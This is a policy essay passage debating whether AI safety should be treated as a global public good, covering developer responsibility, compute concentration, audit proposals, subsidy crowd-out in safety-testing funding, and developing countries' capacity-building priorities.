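Blomquist and colleagues feared that calling safety a global public good would dilute the responsibility of those who build the most advanced systems. The objection has some force because computing power is so concentrated. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. If safety counts as a global public good, a company in either country could present its own failures as a problem for humanity to solve.

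A public good is defined by who benefits, which does not settle who should pay. Clean air benefits a whole city, but the city can still make a factory buy its own filters. The Venice scientists, who used the phrase "global public good", also proposed that developers should have to prove to their governments that their systems were safe. States would require independent audits before release, with auditors given access to the developer's staff and records. The international body could make access to markets depend on meeting common standards.

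This answers the objection in principle, but the duties have no force until governments enact them. The objection is also stronger when applied to funding. Suppose a company would spend $10 million on testing its own model. If an international fund offers to pay $8 million of that, the company may cut its own spending to $2 million, and the public would be paying for tests that would have happened anyway. A fund can avoid this by leaving developers to pay for testing their own systems and instead funding work that no single developer has much reason to do, such as creating verification methods that rivals will trust.

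Developing countries may see a different problem with the phrase, since a focus on safety could push aside their need for skills and equipment. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Training people to assess the most capable models would serve both aims, since the UN panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack that expertise.
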